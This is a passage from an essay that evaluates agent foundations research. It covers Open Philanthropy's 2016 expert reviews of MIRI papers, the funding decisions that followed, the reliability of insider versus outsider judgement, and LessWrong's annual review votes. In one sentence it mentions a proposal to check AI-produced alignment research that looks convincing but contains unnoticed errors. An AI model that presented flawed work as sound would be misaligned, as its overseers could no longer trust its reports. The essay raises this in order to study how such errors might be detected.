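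Progress is harder to grade when a researcher's goals change. Wentworth originally aimed at learning human values, and in 2022 switched to whichever goal is easiest to express in an AI's own concepts. He said this made no difference to his daily work, since almost any plan would need a theory of abstraction. That is a sensible way to choose research under uncertainty, but it also means the failure of any one plan hardly counts against the work. Years without a usable theory of abstraction could count against it, and his updates would let readers notice that.

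The admissions of failure are the most useful part of these reports. Without them, few outsiders would have known about the image editor or how little ARC understands about structure in trained networks. The researchers' favourable grades are less useful, since readers who doubt them have to check the theorems anyway.

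## Expert review commissioned by a funder, 2016–2017

Most donors can't check a theorem about logical uncertainty, so in 2016 Open Philanthropy recruited experts to review MIRI's research while it was deciding how much money to give the organization. Their reviews, nine of which are public, are the most thorough outside assessment agent foundations has had.

### Who reviewed what

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, the online-learning paper from the same month, an unfinished draft by Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about software that reasons about its own proofs.

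At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra hire would contribute and to avoid older work that might involve Christiano, one of its advisors. The sample was therefore better suited to deciding whether to fund more hires than to judging progress on the whole agenda.

Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. Each finished or draft paper on logical uncertainty went to two of them, except the HOL paper, which went to only one because few people had the right background. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference. Two of four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also read each of these papers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential,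 so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially how it might make AI safer. At the end he met the advisors for a day, along with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

Open Philanthropy asked external reviewers whether the results were new, whether the arguments held up, whether the authors knew the earlier literature, and whether the work improved understanding of reasoning by someone who can't work out every consequence of what they know. It also asked how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, with suggested answers ranging from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work that only a few people in the field could do. Reviewers didn't have to comment on AI risk.

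The advisors had to judge whether the obstacle MIRI described was real, how far the paper went towards overcoming it, and how promising the work looked compared with other safety research. Separating these questions was sensible because a professor can assess a proof without a view on superintelligence.

The design had no comparison group, such as papers from a university theory group reviewed by the same professors on the same form, so readers can't tell how strict the reviewers were. The advisors' opinions are also not fully independent, because at least one advisor added to a review after talking to the others.

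### The paper on reflection

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the most favourable external review is of the HOL paper. Some proof-checking programs use HOL (higher-order logic). The paper addresses the Löbian obstacle using the fact that a program can trust a successor whose logic is slightly weaker than its own.

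Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that justifies this trust inside HOL for any chosen number of generations. Each generation uses up one assumption that a certain kind of very large set exists.

The reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose proof software that could do this and called the results "an important milestone". The reviewer roughly estimated that 20 people in the world could have begun such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably have finished it in well under a year. The reviewer thought universities could train a few such people every year but mostly taught more popular subjects, so the number reflects the subject's low popularity as well as its difficulty.

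The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual program that updates itself, and that they apparently had not built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares (2016) accepted this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but it was going slowly because HOL needed work.

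Both advisors whose reviews are public saw the paper as progress on the problem MIRI had set itself, though neither expected the problem to matter much. They doubted that advanced AI would reason mainly by proving theorems. One rated the paper's promise for safety "Fairly typical", and the other rated it "Less promising than usual" despite thinking it the most impressive MIRI work they had seen. The second advisor also suggested easier ways to avoid the problem, such as letting an AI improve one component at a time as long as each kept some simple properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help.

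### The papers behind logical induction

The external reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* did not dispute the mathematics, but they questioned its purpose. One saw no reason to think that the properties in the paper were the right ones to want. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, which means roughly that each further step of refinement squares it. Anyone who stopped the calculation early would also not know whether the current probability was close to the final one, and the reviewer suspected that no program could determine this in general. *Logical Induction* later proved a similar limitation of its own method, so the objection applies to the better result too.

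This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their authors were smart but lacked "real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer told readers to be very skeptical of this remark. The other reviewer wanted natural examples where the new method gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He was less worried about the method's doubly exponential running time, which he took mainly to mean that the method is computable, since the existing ideals of induction can't be computed at all.

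An advisor objected that the paper's guarantees concern only what a system will eventually believe. A system could satisfy them and still be certain today of something it hasn't proved. The advisor was more interested in a remark on MIRI's blog that the researchers had a second notion of good reasoning and were finding it hard to reconcile with the first. "I could imagine that panning out," the advisor wrote, though logical induction had already reconciled the two.

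The online-learning paper got the harshest reviews. One external reviewer found several problems in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on. The proof tests forecasters on a selected run of predictions, and requires each test to be a fair bet given the information it is conditioned on. But the definitions seemed to include in that information how long the run would last, which could depend on later outcomes. Suppose a game of coin tosses ends at the first tails. Anyone who knows that it lasted five tosses knows that the first four were heads, so those tosses weren't fair bets for that person. The proof also applied an inequality that holds for fixed numbers to a number that depended on chance.

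The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired "with considerable effort". Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper, then posted clarifications showing that the quantities depended only on earlier observations, and MIRI added them to the paper. Soares didn't mention the inequality in his reply, though the reviewer had suggested a remedy for it. The most concrete benefit of the review was that a specialist read a MIRI proof line by line and the published version improved.

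The same reviewer thought a postdoc or junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The second external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could do it in "a day or two". Soares later said on a forum that the proof had taken less than a week, so the estimates were reasonable. They support the view that this paper wasn't a technical feat.

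The reviewers seem to have made mistakes as well. The first asked why the paper didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better total scores. Soares answered that this method fails on the paper's own example of repeated coin tosses. The second reviewer didn't believe the paper would lead to significant future work. By then MIRI already had logical induction, and MIRI thought the April papers had led directly to that result.

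Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither April paper was especially compelling alone. He found it interesting that the simplest methods for the two tasks didn't fit together, and he had told Beckstead beforehand that he counted the pair as a single result. But the external reviewers apparently got only one of the two papers each, so none of them was in a good position to judge the finding MIRI cared about most.

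The reviews of Kosoy's draft are not public. Open Philanthropy described them as very mixed.

### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It asked the advisors to judge MIRI's overall productivity from the papers under review. They compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time.

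This comparison became the best-known line of the review, but it is easy to read too much into it. It summarizes a conversation, the upper end of its range is three times the lower end, and it covers only a selection of MIRI's work. By Soares's count, MIRI released ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The estimate was still unflattering, because MIRI had picked the assessed results as particularly noteworthy and had spent $1.65 million in 2015.

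Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within twenty years. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

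Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Many of its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail, it might bring more people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy's staff also doubted their own assessment, because so few people were clearly qualified to make it. They thought someone could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so the size of the grant is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

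### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. For each paper, Soares gave the probabilities of a "bad", "meh" and "good" response from external reviewers. The last column below sorts the actual reviews into the same classes, and this sorting is a matter of judgement.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | External reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One good |
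| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two meh |
| Online-learning paper | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two bad |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, unpublished |

Soares's forecasts look accurate in aggregate. For the five published external reviews, his probabilities add up to about 0.7 good, 3 meh and 1.4 bad, and the actual results were one good, two meh and two bad. But he was wrong about which paper would do well. The HOL paper impressed its reviewer the most, and he had given it only a 10% chance of "good".

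The Brier score measures this. For each review, it is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each class and what happened (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the other two). A perfect forecaster scores 0. Soares averages 0.66, and someone who gave every class a one-in-three chance would average 0.67.

His score depends heavily on how the reviews are classified. The first review of *Inductive Coherence* could count as bad, which would worsen it to 0.82. If the first review of the online-learning paper counted as meh instead, his score would improve to 0.57. Five reviews are too few to show whether he did better than chance.

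His predictions in words were more accurate. He expected reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct but the purpose unclear. He also expected people to complain that the online-learning paper ignored obvious simplifications, and two reviewers did. But he wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer thought the proofs had some. He expected a few readers of the HOL paper to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel, but its external reviewer explained why Gödel's theorem does not rule it out.

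According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without a much longer conversation, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence of failure.

The HOL review counts against this excuse, because that reviewer saw the point of the paper without a long conversation. But proof-checking software is an established subject and Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, so the reviewer already knew why such work is worth doing. Papers that try to start a new subject lack that advantage. In 2017, Dewey doubted that poor communication explained the bad reviews, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately. He thought people who had misunderstood the work would have been less careful and more dismissive.

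### MIRI's reply and the missing paper

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it described the reviews as "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. It was more confident than the reviewers that the April papers were steps in the right direction, because of the unpublished result that followed. MIRI suggested that the reviewers might have missed this because its writing was weak or because the importance of the results was hard to judge from the papers alone.

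Soares traced most of his remaining disagreement with the advisors to two beliefs, which reviews of individual theorems can't settle. He thought it would be very hard to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of advanced AI people build first.

MIRI had also offered Open Philanthropy *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the 2016 paper on reflective oracles. Soares gave it a better than 40% chance of a "good" external review, higher than he gave any paper the reviewers saw. Open Philanthropy left it out. The rule about conflicts of interest is a likely reason, since Christiano had helped invent reflective oracles, but Soares later said only that the paper didn't meet some other criteria. He added that if he had been choosing for technical impressiveness, he might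 have sent this paper and Critch's work on cooperation between bounded programs instead of the two April papers.

So the reviewers never saw some of the work that MIRI thought most likely to impress them. That weakens the verdict on MIRI's technical ability, though perhaps less than MIRI's supporters might hope. The grain of truth paper also had a gap, which Wyeth and colleagues acknowledged and repaired in 2025. A reviewer as careful as the one who criticized the online-learning proofs might have found it in 2016.

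### Proving theorems or building a theory

In late 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, explained on a forum why he was donating to MIRI. He agreed with some of Open Philanthropy's assessment but called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He knew the doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented, a much higher bar than the wording suggested. He also thought it easier to make quick progress on the details of an established field than to find good foundations for a new one, where stating a problem in technical terms can be the important step even if the solution is then easy.

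In the comments he suggested that the reviewers had measured how impressive the theorems were, while he cared about whether MIRI was building a useful theory. Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, disagreed, saying that he and at least some of the others cared a lot about theory-building. As evidence he quoted the reviewer who had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, an objection to the choice of definitions that would apply however impressive the proofs were.

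Cotton-Barratt conceded that theory-building had been a significant part of the review. He had earlier taken complaints about it to be about unclear writing. The remaining disagreement was over how to treat work whose value is hard to see. MIRI might be building something useful and explaining it badly, or it might not have much to explain. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt and thought Open Philanthropy had not.

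They also had slightly different standards for definitions. Steinhardt thought people can't judge a definition apart from the theory they can build on it. Cotton-Barratt answered that the right definition sometimes makes an important question easy to answer without sophisticated theory.

Logical induction bears on both positions. Its definition supports dozens of theorems, which is what Steinhardt asked for. One is that every logical inductor is inductively coherent, so the property that puzzled the reviewer follows from a much broader and better-motivated one. The reviewer's question was a good one, but the paper under review didn't contain this answer.

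### One enthusiastic reviewer

About a year after the first grant, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, more in total than the $3 million it had decided against in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the money depended on MIRI's ability to raise an equal amount from other supporters.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing its support. First, it had since made several other grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Second, a machine-learning researcher had given logical induction a "very positive review". The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was rated as outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with all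 these qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

The review is evidence in favour of logical induction, since most people who had read logical induction's two predecessors separately were unimpressed. But Open Philanthropy had been looking for such a reviewer, and the longer a funder looks, the more likely it is to find one enthusiast, even for mediocre work. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many other people it had asked about logical induction. On balance, its advisors' views still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. It claimed only that there was now a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

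When a forum user asked for the reviewer's reasons, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share them or the reviewer's identity. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewer admired the mathematics, expected it to make AI safer, or both. The critical reviews of 2016 are more useful in this respect because anyone can compare their objections with the papers.

### Later grants

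In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, and that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research. It awarded MIRI $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and another $7.7 million over two years in 2020. The 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant together covered roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021.

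The public explanations of these two grants are a few sentences long and contain no new reviews of papers. Both times, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and outside advisors read material from several organizations, discussed it and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, after which Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. Such a vote depends on all of an organization's work and on how much more money it can use, so the larger grants are not evidence that MIRI's theorems had improved.

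Rice and Manheim, working outside MIRI, later sorted the arguments for this kind of research but did not referee its results. A second round of reviews in 2019 or 2020 would also have had less published work to assess, because by then MIRI was keeping most new results private.

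## Whether outsiders can recognize progress

MIRI warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress. This warning rests on the broader claim that only people deep in a problem can tell good work on it from bad. If that is true, reviews by professors can't show whether agent foundations is advancing, and donors have to trust the people doing the work.

### The case for insiders

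In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky gave the bluntest argument that outsiders can't recognize progress. He wrote that the whole field of AI safety lacks a "recognition function" for telling real progress from the appearance of it, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He didn't think hiring famous geniuses at $5 million each would help, because they "cannot tell the difference between good and bad work", and the funder couldn't either unless Yudkowsky checked everything. Such people, he argued, usually made their names in subjects where others can quickly see which results are good, and they may do less well elsewhere. He was slightly more hopeful about a credible promise to pay well for good work after someone has done it.

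This gives little reason to trust insiders. Yudkowsky also said that most people in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. His test for a peer was whether someone could have written his list without prompting, and he thought nobody else had. If only he meets that standard, nobody else is qualified to notice his mistakes, and he said some of his analysis was bound to be wrong.

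Wentworth made a more general argument in two 2020 posts, *What Money Cannot Buy* and *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Even if someone knows how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, Jeff Bezos can't buy the cure, because he can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth applied this to alignment. He used a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. A client this ignorant doesn't notice when the work has failed, so trial and error won't help. But Wentworth thought a client who understands a little more will usually do a little better, which suggests there is no sharp line between insiders and outsiders.

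A reviewer of the post objected that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If it weren't, someone who had solved alignment would find it no easier to convince people than someone with a wrong answer. The cancer example supports the reviewer more than it supports Wentworth. Bezos can't pick the right researcher in advance, but once a cure exists, doctors can give it to patients and see who recovers. Agent foundations is harder to judge because it has no comparable test for whether a definition is right.

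Soares made a milder claim in 2016, when he hoped that a track record would let outsiders judge the mathematical intuitions he found hard to convey. On this view outsiders are only temporarily at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is a weaker excuse ten years later. Soares also thought a very able outsider could recognize the work, since he expected Scott Aaronson, or someone of similar ability, to be at least a little excited on seeing the two April 2016 papers side by side.

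### Dewey's missing advocates

Dewey argued in 2017 that if HRAD were good basic science of AI, a reasonable number of outside AI researchers would recognize it as such, even if its style was foreign to them. HRAD had won fewer strong advocates than he would have expected. He took this as evidence that it was less likely to be good basic science, and less likely to apply to AI systems like those of 2017. He said he didn't know how many advocates would change his mind.

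He accepted that the indifference was partly social, since MIRI worked outside universities and didn't write like academics. But MIRI had also proposed work on corrigibility and value specification, which did attract outsiders. Researchers and students at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, were publishing on these topics, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. If MIRI's writing style and position outside universities fully explained the indifference, they should have put people off these topics too. The comparison is imperfect because both topics are closer to ordinary machine learning than logical uncertainty is.

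Dewey gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed the low uptake to social dynamics and poor communication. His confidence came mostly from talking to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and partly from the lack of good objections.

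He didn't extend the same excuse to the rest of HRAD, because he had no comparable group of outsiders who had studied that work closely and been impressed by it. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had studied it most closely for him. He had talked with them at length and was fairly sure their doubts came from technical knowledge and research taste. Their opinion was probably his biggest single piece of evidence on this point.

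Dewey gave a lot of weight to a few outsiders who had done the reading and much less to the silence of those who hadn't. That is sensible, but it makes his conclusion depend on whom he happened to consult, and he didn't name the philosophers.

In Newcomb's problem, MIRI's decision theories recommend taking only the closed box. According to the post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists would take both boxes and 21% only one, compared with 39% and 31% of philosophers as a whole. The post calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". But they have studied the problem most, so anyone who thinks immersion qualifies someone to judge should count their answer against MIRI. MIRI's supporters could reply that training in the standard theory has entrenched a mistake, but long immersion could then entrench mistakes at MIRI too. The survey is also only indirect evidence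 about MIRI's work, because someone who would take both boxes might still think MIRI's theories are an important contribution.

### What a predicted rejection can show

If someone predicts that outsiders will be unimpressed whether or not there has been progress, an unimpressed reaction is no evidence either way. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of that reaction if there has been real progress, divided by its probability if there hasn't. Multiplying the odds of progress by this ratio gives the new odds. If the reaction is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

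Suppose you start 30% confident that a field has made real progress (odds of 3 to 7). The percentages below are invented. Outsiders can't tell good work from bad in the first two rows, but sometimes can in the last two.

| Assumption | Reaction | Probability if progress | Probability if none | Ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell | Unimpressed | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |
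| Outsiders can't tell | Impressed | 10% | 10% | 1 | 30% |
| Outsiders can sometimes tell | Unimpressed | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |
| Outsiders can sometimes tell | Impressed | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |

If outsiders can't tell good work from bad, their rejection leaves your estimate at 30%. It doesn't refute the insiders, but they can't count it as a successful prediction, because people who think the work is worthless predicted it too. In that case, outsiders' praise is no evidence either, so anyone who dismisses the critical reviews of 2016 because outsiders can't judge the work must also dismiss the favourable review of logical induction that helped MIRI win its larger grant.

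If outsiders can sometimes recognize good work, as Dewey assumed, a poor reception lowers your confidence that the work is good only from 30% to 21%, because good work is often received poorly too. A good reception raises it to 77%. This is why a few informed advocates would have mattered so much to Dewey.

People mostly stay in a field because they believe in it, so insiders might approve of its work 95% of the time if it is making progress and 80% of the time if it isn't. If you start out 30% confident that the field is making progress, their approval raises your confidence only to 34%, while their disapproval lowers it to about 10%. On these numbers, insiders' doubts are much more informative than their enthusiasm, which is a reason to take Garrabrant's remark about MIRI's slow progress seriously.

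The 2016 reviews suggest that outsiders can judge whether a proof is correct and, to some extent, how hard it was to find. The reviewers reacted differently to different papers, which we wouldn't expect if they couldn't tell good work from bad. One admired the paper on proof-checking software, and another found gaps that MIRI's researchers had missed in the online-learning proofs. Outsiders may be worse at judging whether a definition will turn out to matter, and the insiders' claim is most plausible there.

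### How groups come to agree

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that researchers in a mature science share a *paradigm*, a set of model problems and solutions from which they learn what good work looks like. Shared problems make agreement easier because people can see that something doesn't work without agreeing on why. When somebody gets it working, even those who dislike the theory behind it have to give it some credit. An individual researcher may do better to ask whether an idea brings them closer to understanding, but colleagues can't directly check the answer. Occasionally a new idea clears up a confusion for nearly everyone at once, as the definition of computability did, but researchers can't rely on this happening.

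Philosophers have had few such successes. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers accepts that there are many kinds of philosophical progress but concentrates on convergence on true answers to the big questions. By then, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven, but none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) had led to universal agreement. When Chalmers and David Bourget surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, the most popular answer had less than 60% support on 23 of 30 questions. Philosophers have since published a great deal more, but according to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) they are still not converging on the big questions.

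Chalmers thinks philosophers agree less than mathematicians and scientists partly because proofs and experiments start from premises that nearly everyone accepts, while philosophical arguments almost always include one that an opponent can easily reject. Critics of a view force its defenders to refine it but rarely to give it up. Formal methods haven't done much to change this, because connecting a formal result to the philosophical question requires a further premise, which people can reject instead.

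Anyone who follows the proofs has to accept the theorems about logical inductors, but a critic can still deny that advanced AI will resemble a logical inductor. Researchers in agent foundations agree that Armstrong's original design for an off switch fails, but they don't agree on a replacement. Philosophers, too, agree most readily that some specific view is wrong. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith similarly expects people to evaluate experiments and mathematics well. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where they have to rely on "just thinking about it" and have a much weaker record of reaching consensus.

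Some members of a field can be right even when the field is slow to agree. Chalmers allows that a small group, such as the logical empiricists of the early twentieth century, may converge on the truth without persuading anyone else. He also thinks a person can know something from a good argument even if their peers reject it, but that a community divided over a question can't claim to collectively know the answer. A researcher in agent foundations could therefore be justifiably confident in a definition while donors still have no good reason to share that confidence.

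### Checks that need no special insight

Progress is much easier to judge when someone stated the problem precisely before anyone solved it, because the judge only has to compare the answer with the question. This works best when the problem came from outside the field, as the grain of truth problem did, because the people who posed it already know what would count as an answer. The judge may still need help deciding whether the problem was worth solving.

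People with unusual insight can demonstrate it to others by forecasting something that is more likely if they are right than if they are wrong. Soares's expectation of lukewarm reviews does not meet this condition. A better forecast might be that within three years, researchers with no ties to MIRI will need a particular definition to prove a theorem of their own. Suppose the chance of that is 30% if the definition is fruitful and 5% if it isn't. The odds that the definition is fruitful would then rise sixfold if the forecast came true and fall by about a quarter if it didn't. Anyone could check the outcome by reading the later proof.

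A judge doesn't have to trust anyone's reasoning from the definitions to the theorem if a machine has checked the proof. A proof checker would have rejected the online-learning proofs until someone filled the gaps, and would probably have exposed the gap in the grain of truth paper in 2016 instead of 2025. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of much harder theorems, so researchers have less excuse for leaving important results unchecked. The judge still has to read the definitions, because the software can't check whether they describe anything real. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that experiments have a similar weakness, since some researchers probably aren't measuring what they think they are.

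Researchers could also test how well outsiders judge this kind of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems may soon produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices. It proposes giving non-experts different kinds of help and comparing their judgements with those of experts. In agent foundations, the experts' judgement is itself disputed, so old proposals with known faults would make a better test. Someone could show mathematicians the 2015 off-switch design without its refutation and count how many find the flaw.

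## Community votes, literature reviews, bets and prizes

Most research in agent foundations first appears on forums. According to *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), researchers publish a substantial part of alignment work on the Alignment Forum, a curated site where ideas spread quickly but end up scattered. Readers comment and give upvotes, which the site calls karma. People have also tried slower ways of judging the work, including an annual vote, reviews for donors, a bet, cash prizes and, much later, formal peer review.

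### The annual vote on LessWrong

LessWrong is the larger discussion site that also carries the Alignment Forum's posts. Every winter, its users review posts that are at least a year old. *Vote in the LessWrong review!* explains that this annual Review is meant to give authors better long-term feedback and to establish which of the site's ideas were best. Users nominate posts, write reviews, and then vote on the posts that received at least one review. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 579 of 5,330 posts were nominated and 168 reached the final vote. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* asks reviewers how a post affected their thinking and actions, whether its claims are accurate, and whether they could test any part of it.

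The first vote, on posts from 2018, was noisy. *2018 Review* reports that 59 of 430 eligible users took part, and the typical post got votes from 17 of them. Moderately strong votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places. Each voter had 500 points, and one spent 465 of them against "Realism about Rationality". In that post, Richard Ngo argued that people shouldn't expect a clean mathematical theory of rationality, though much of agent foundations depends on the hope that one exists.

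The table shows how some agent foundations posts did in that vote and in three later ones, based on *2019 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. Places in the table start from one, although the site numbers its 2021 and 2023 lists from zero. The 2019 places are based only on votes from users with at least 1,000 karma.

| Posts from | Voters | Posts in the vote | Places |
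|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 59 | 75 | "Embedded Agents" 1st, "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" 6th |
| 2019 | 88 | 116 | "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" 3rd, "Selection vs Control" 11th |
| 2021 | 238 | 149 | "The Plan" 22nd, "Finite Factored Sets" 24th, "Selection Theorems" 25th |
| 2023 | 408 | 214 | "Natural Abstractions" 14th, "Natural Latents" 17th, "The Learning-Theoretic Agenda" 47th, "FixDT" 57th |

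"Embedded Agents", by Demski and Garrabrant, opens *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated series that reorganizes MIRI's research problems around the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. One review, apparently of this post, recommended it as "the friendliest explanation to MIRI's research agenda" then available. Another illustrated post by Demski, which explains a result on logical uncertainty, was the only one of the 75 that nobody voted against. Readers seem to have rewarded good explanations. These help a field because people can't build on ideas they don't understand, but a high ranking is weak evidence that the ideas explained are right. Logical induction, the field's best-known theorem, came out in 2016, too early to be eligible for any of these votes.

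The drop from first place to fourteenth is also weak evidence of decline. The 2023 vote had nearly three times as many posts and seven times as many voters, and many of those voters probably came for other subjects.

Since the 2023 Review, the site has multiplied each vote by a number that rises with the voter's karma, usually to eight or nine for long-standing members and to 14 for a few. Users get karma from each other, so this gives more weight to people whose opinions the community already likes. Authors can't vote for their own posts, but a voter pointed out after the first Review that they could still help their own posts by voting down everyone else's.

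Voters don't always favor the insiders' side. A long critique of Wentworth's theory by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner came 14th for 2023, ahead of Wentworth's own "Natural Latents". "There are no coherence theorems", which Thornley co-wrote, came 200th. It argues that no theorem shows agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation, and Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences depends on that claim. "Why Not Subagents?", by Wentworth and Lorell, argues that such agents would have reason to complete their preferences, and it came 79th. The rankings show which posts voters preferred, but judging who is right requires reading the arguments. One voter complained in the comments on *Vote in the LessWrong review!* that much of the AI material was too technical for them to make an informed choice.

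### Second thoughts

The written reviews are more informative than the ranking. Alexander Turner wrote that his 2018 post on impact measures had not communicated its key insights well, and that he was writing a new series to replace it. Daniel Filan still endorsed his post on why a bottle cap isn't an optimizer. He thought its main contribution was the question of what definition of optimization would avoid such counterexamples. That question was still in use five years later, in 2023, when Altair put the bottle cap on his own list of test cases.

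Ngo's post did worse under review. One reviewer had argued about it at length with Demski and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The reviewer concluded that the post was "not fit for purpose" because the three of them had taken "realism about rationality" to mean different things, a problem that a vote could not have revealed.

Reviews only help if people write them. Garrabrant co-wrote "Thoughts on Human Models", which argues for looking into AI systems that don't model people. When it placed low in the vote on 2019 posts, a colleague of Garrabrant's called it one of the five or so most important posts for AI safety of the previous five years. The colleague had not reviewed it, partly because they thought praise from a co-worker should carry little weight, so the debate took place after the vote instead. Garrabrant said that it seems very hard to separate safe from dangerous reasoning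 about people, but easier to check that a system is thinking only about, say, transistors. Shah doubted that the risks of modelling people were nearly as large as the risk of failing to align AI at all.

In the latest completed Review, which covered posts from 2024, 363 people voted and 94 wrote reviews. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives first place to Joe Carlsmith, whose essays took six of the top fifty places. It names Kosoy the leading reviewer and praises her for her coherent worldview and for choosing posts that other reviewers tend to neglect. So a researcher in agent foundations did much of the judging that year. One reviewer wrote that they had thought about Max Harms's series on corrigibility more than about all the other 2024 posts combined.

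LessWrong also shows a market estimate of a post's chance of reaching the top fifty, a feature kave (2024) announced in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*. The estimates come from betting with play money, so they contain information only if somebody bets. The market *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty* opened at 14% and later stood at 24%. About a month after Altair published *Agent foundations*, the site showed 14% for that post, which suggests that nobody had bet on it.

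### Reviews for donors and newcomers

From 2016 to 2021, a donor who writes as Larks published a yearly review of AI safety research to help other donors choose between organizations. Larks compared each group's output with its budget, much as an analyst would assess a company, and asked how much insight each paper added and whether someone else would have written it anyway. In the first review, MIRI did very well on the second question because hardly anyone else would have produced its agent foundations work.

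Larks called logical induction "very impressive" but admitted not really following the mathematics of *Inductive Coherence*. Larks also thought the mathematics of the 2016 grain of truth paper seemed impressive, but did not report the gap in its proof. A later review, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, describes MIRI's work as "hard to independently judge". Larks was, however, more detached than most of the field's judges. The first review criticized Open Philanthropy for the personal ties it had disclosed when assessing MIRI, arguing that analysts shouldn't live with the people they assess.

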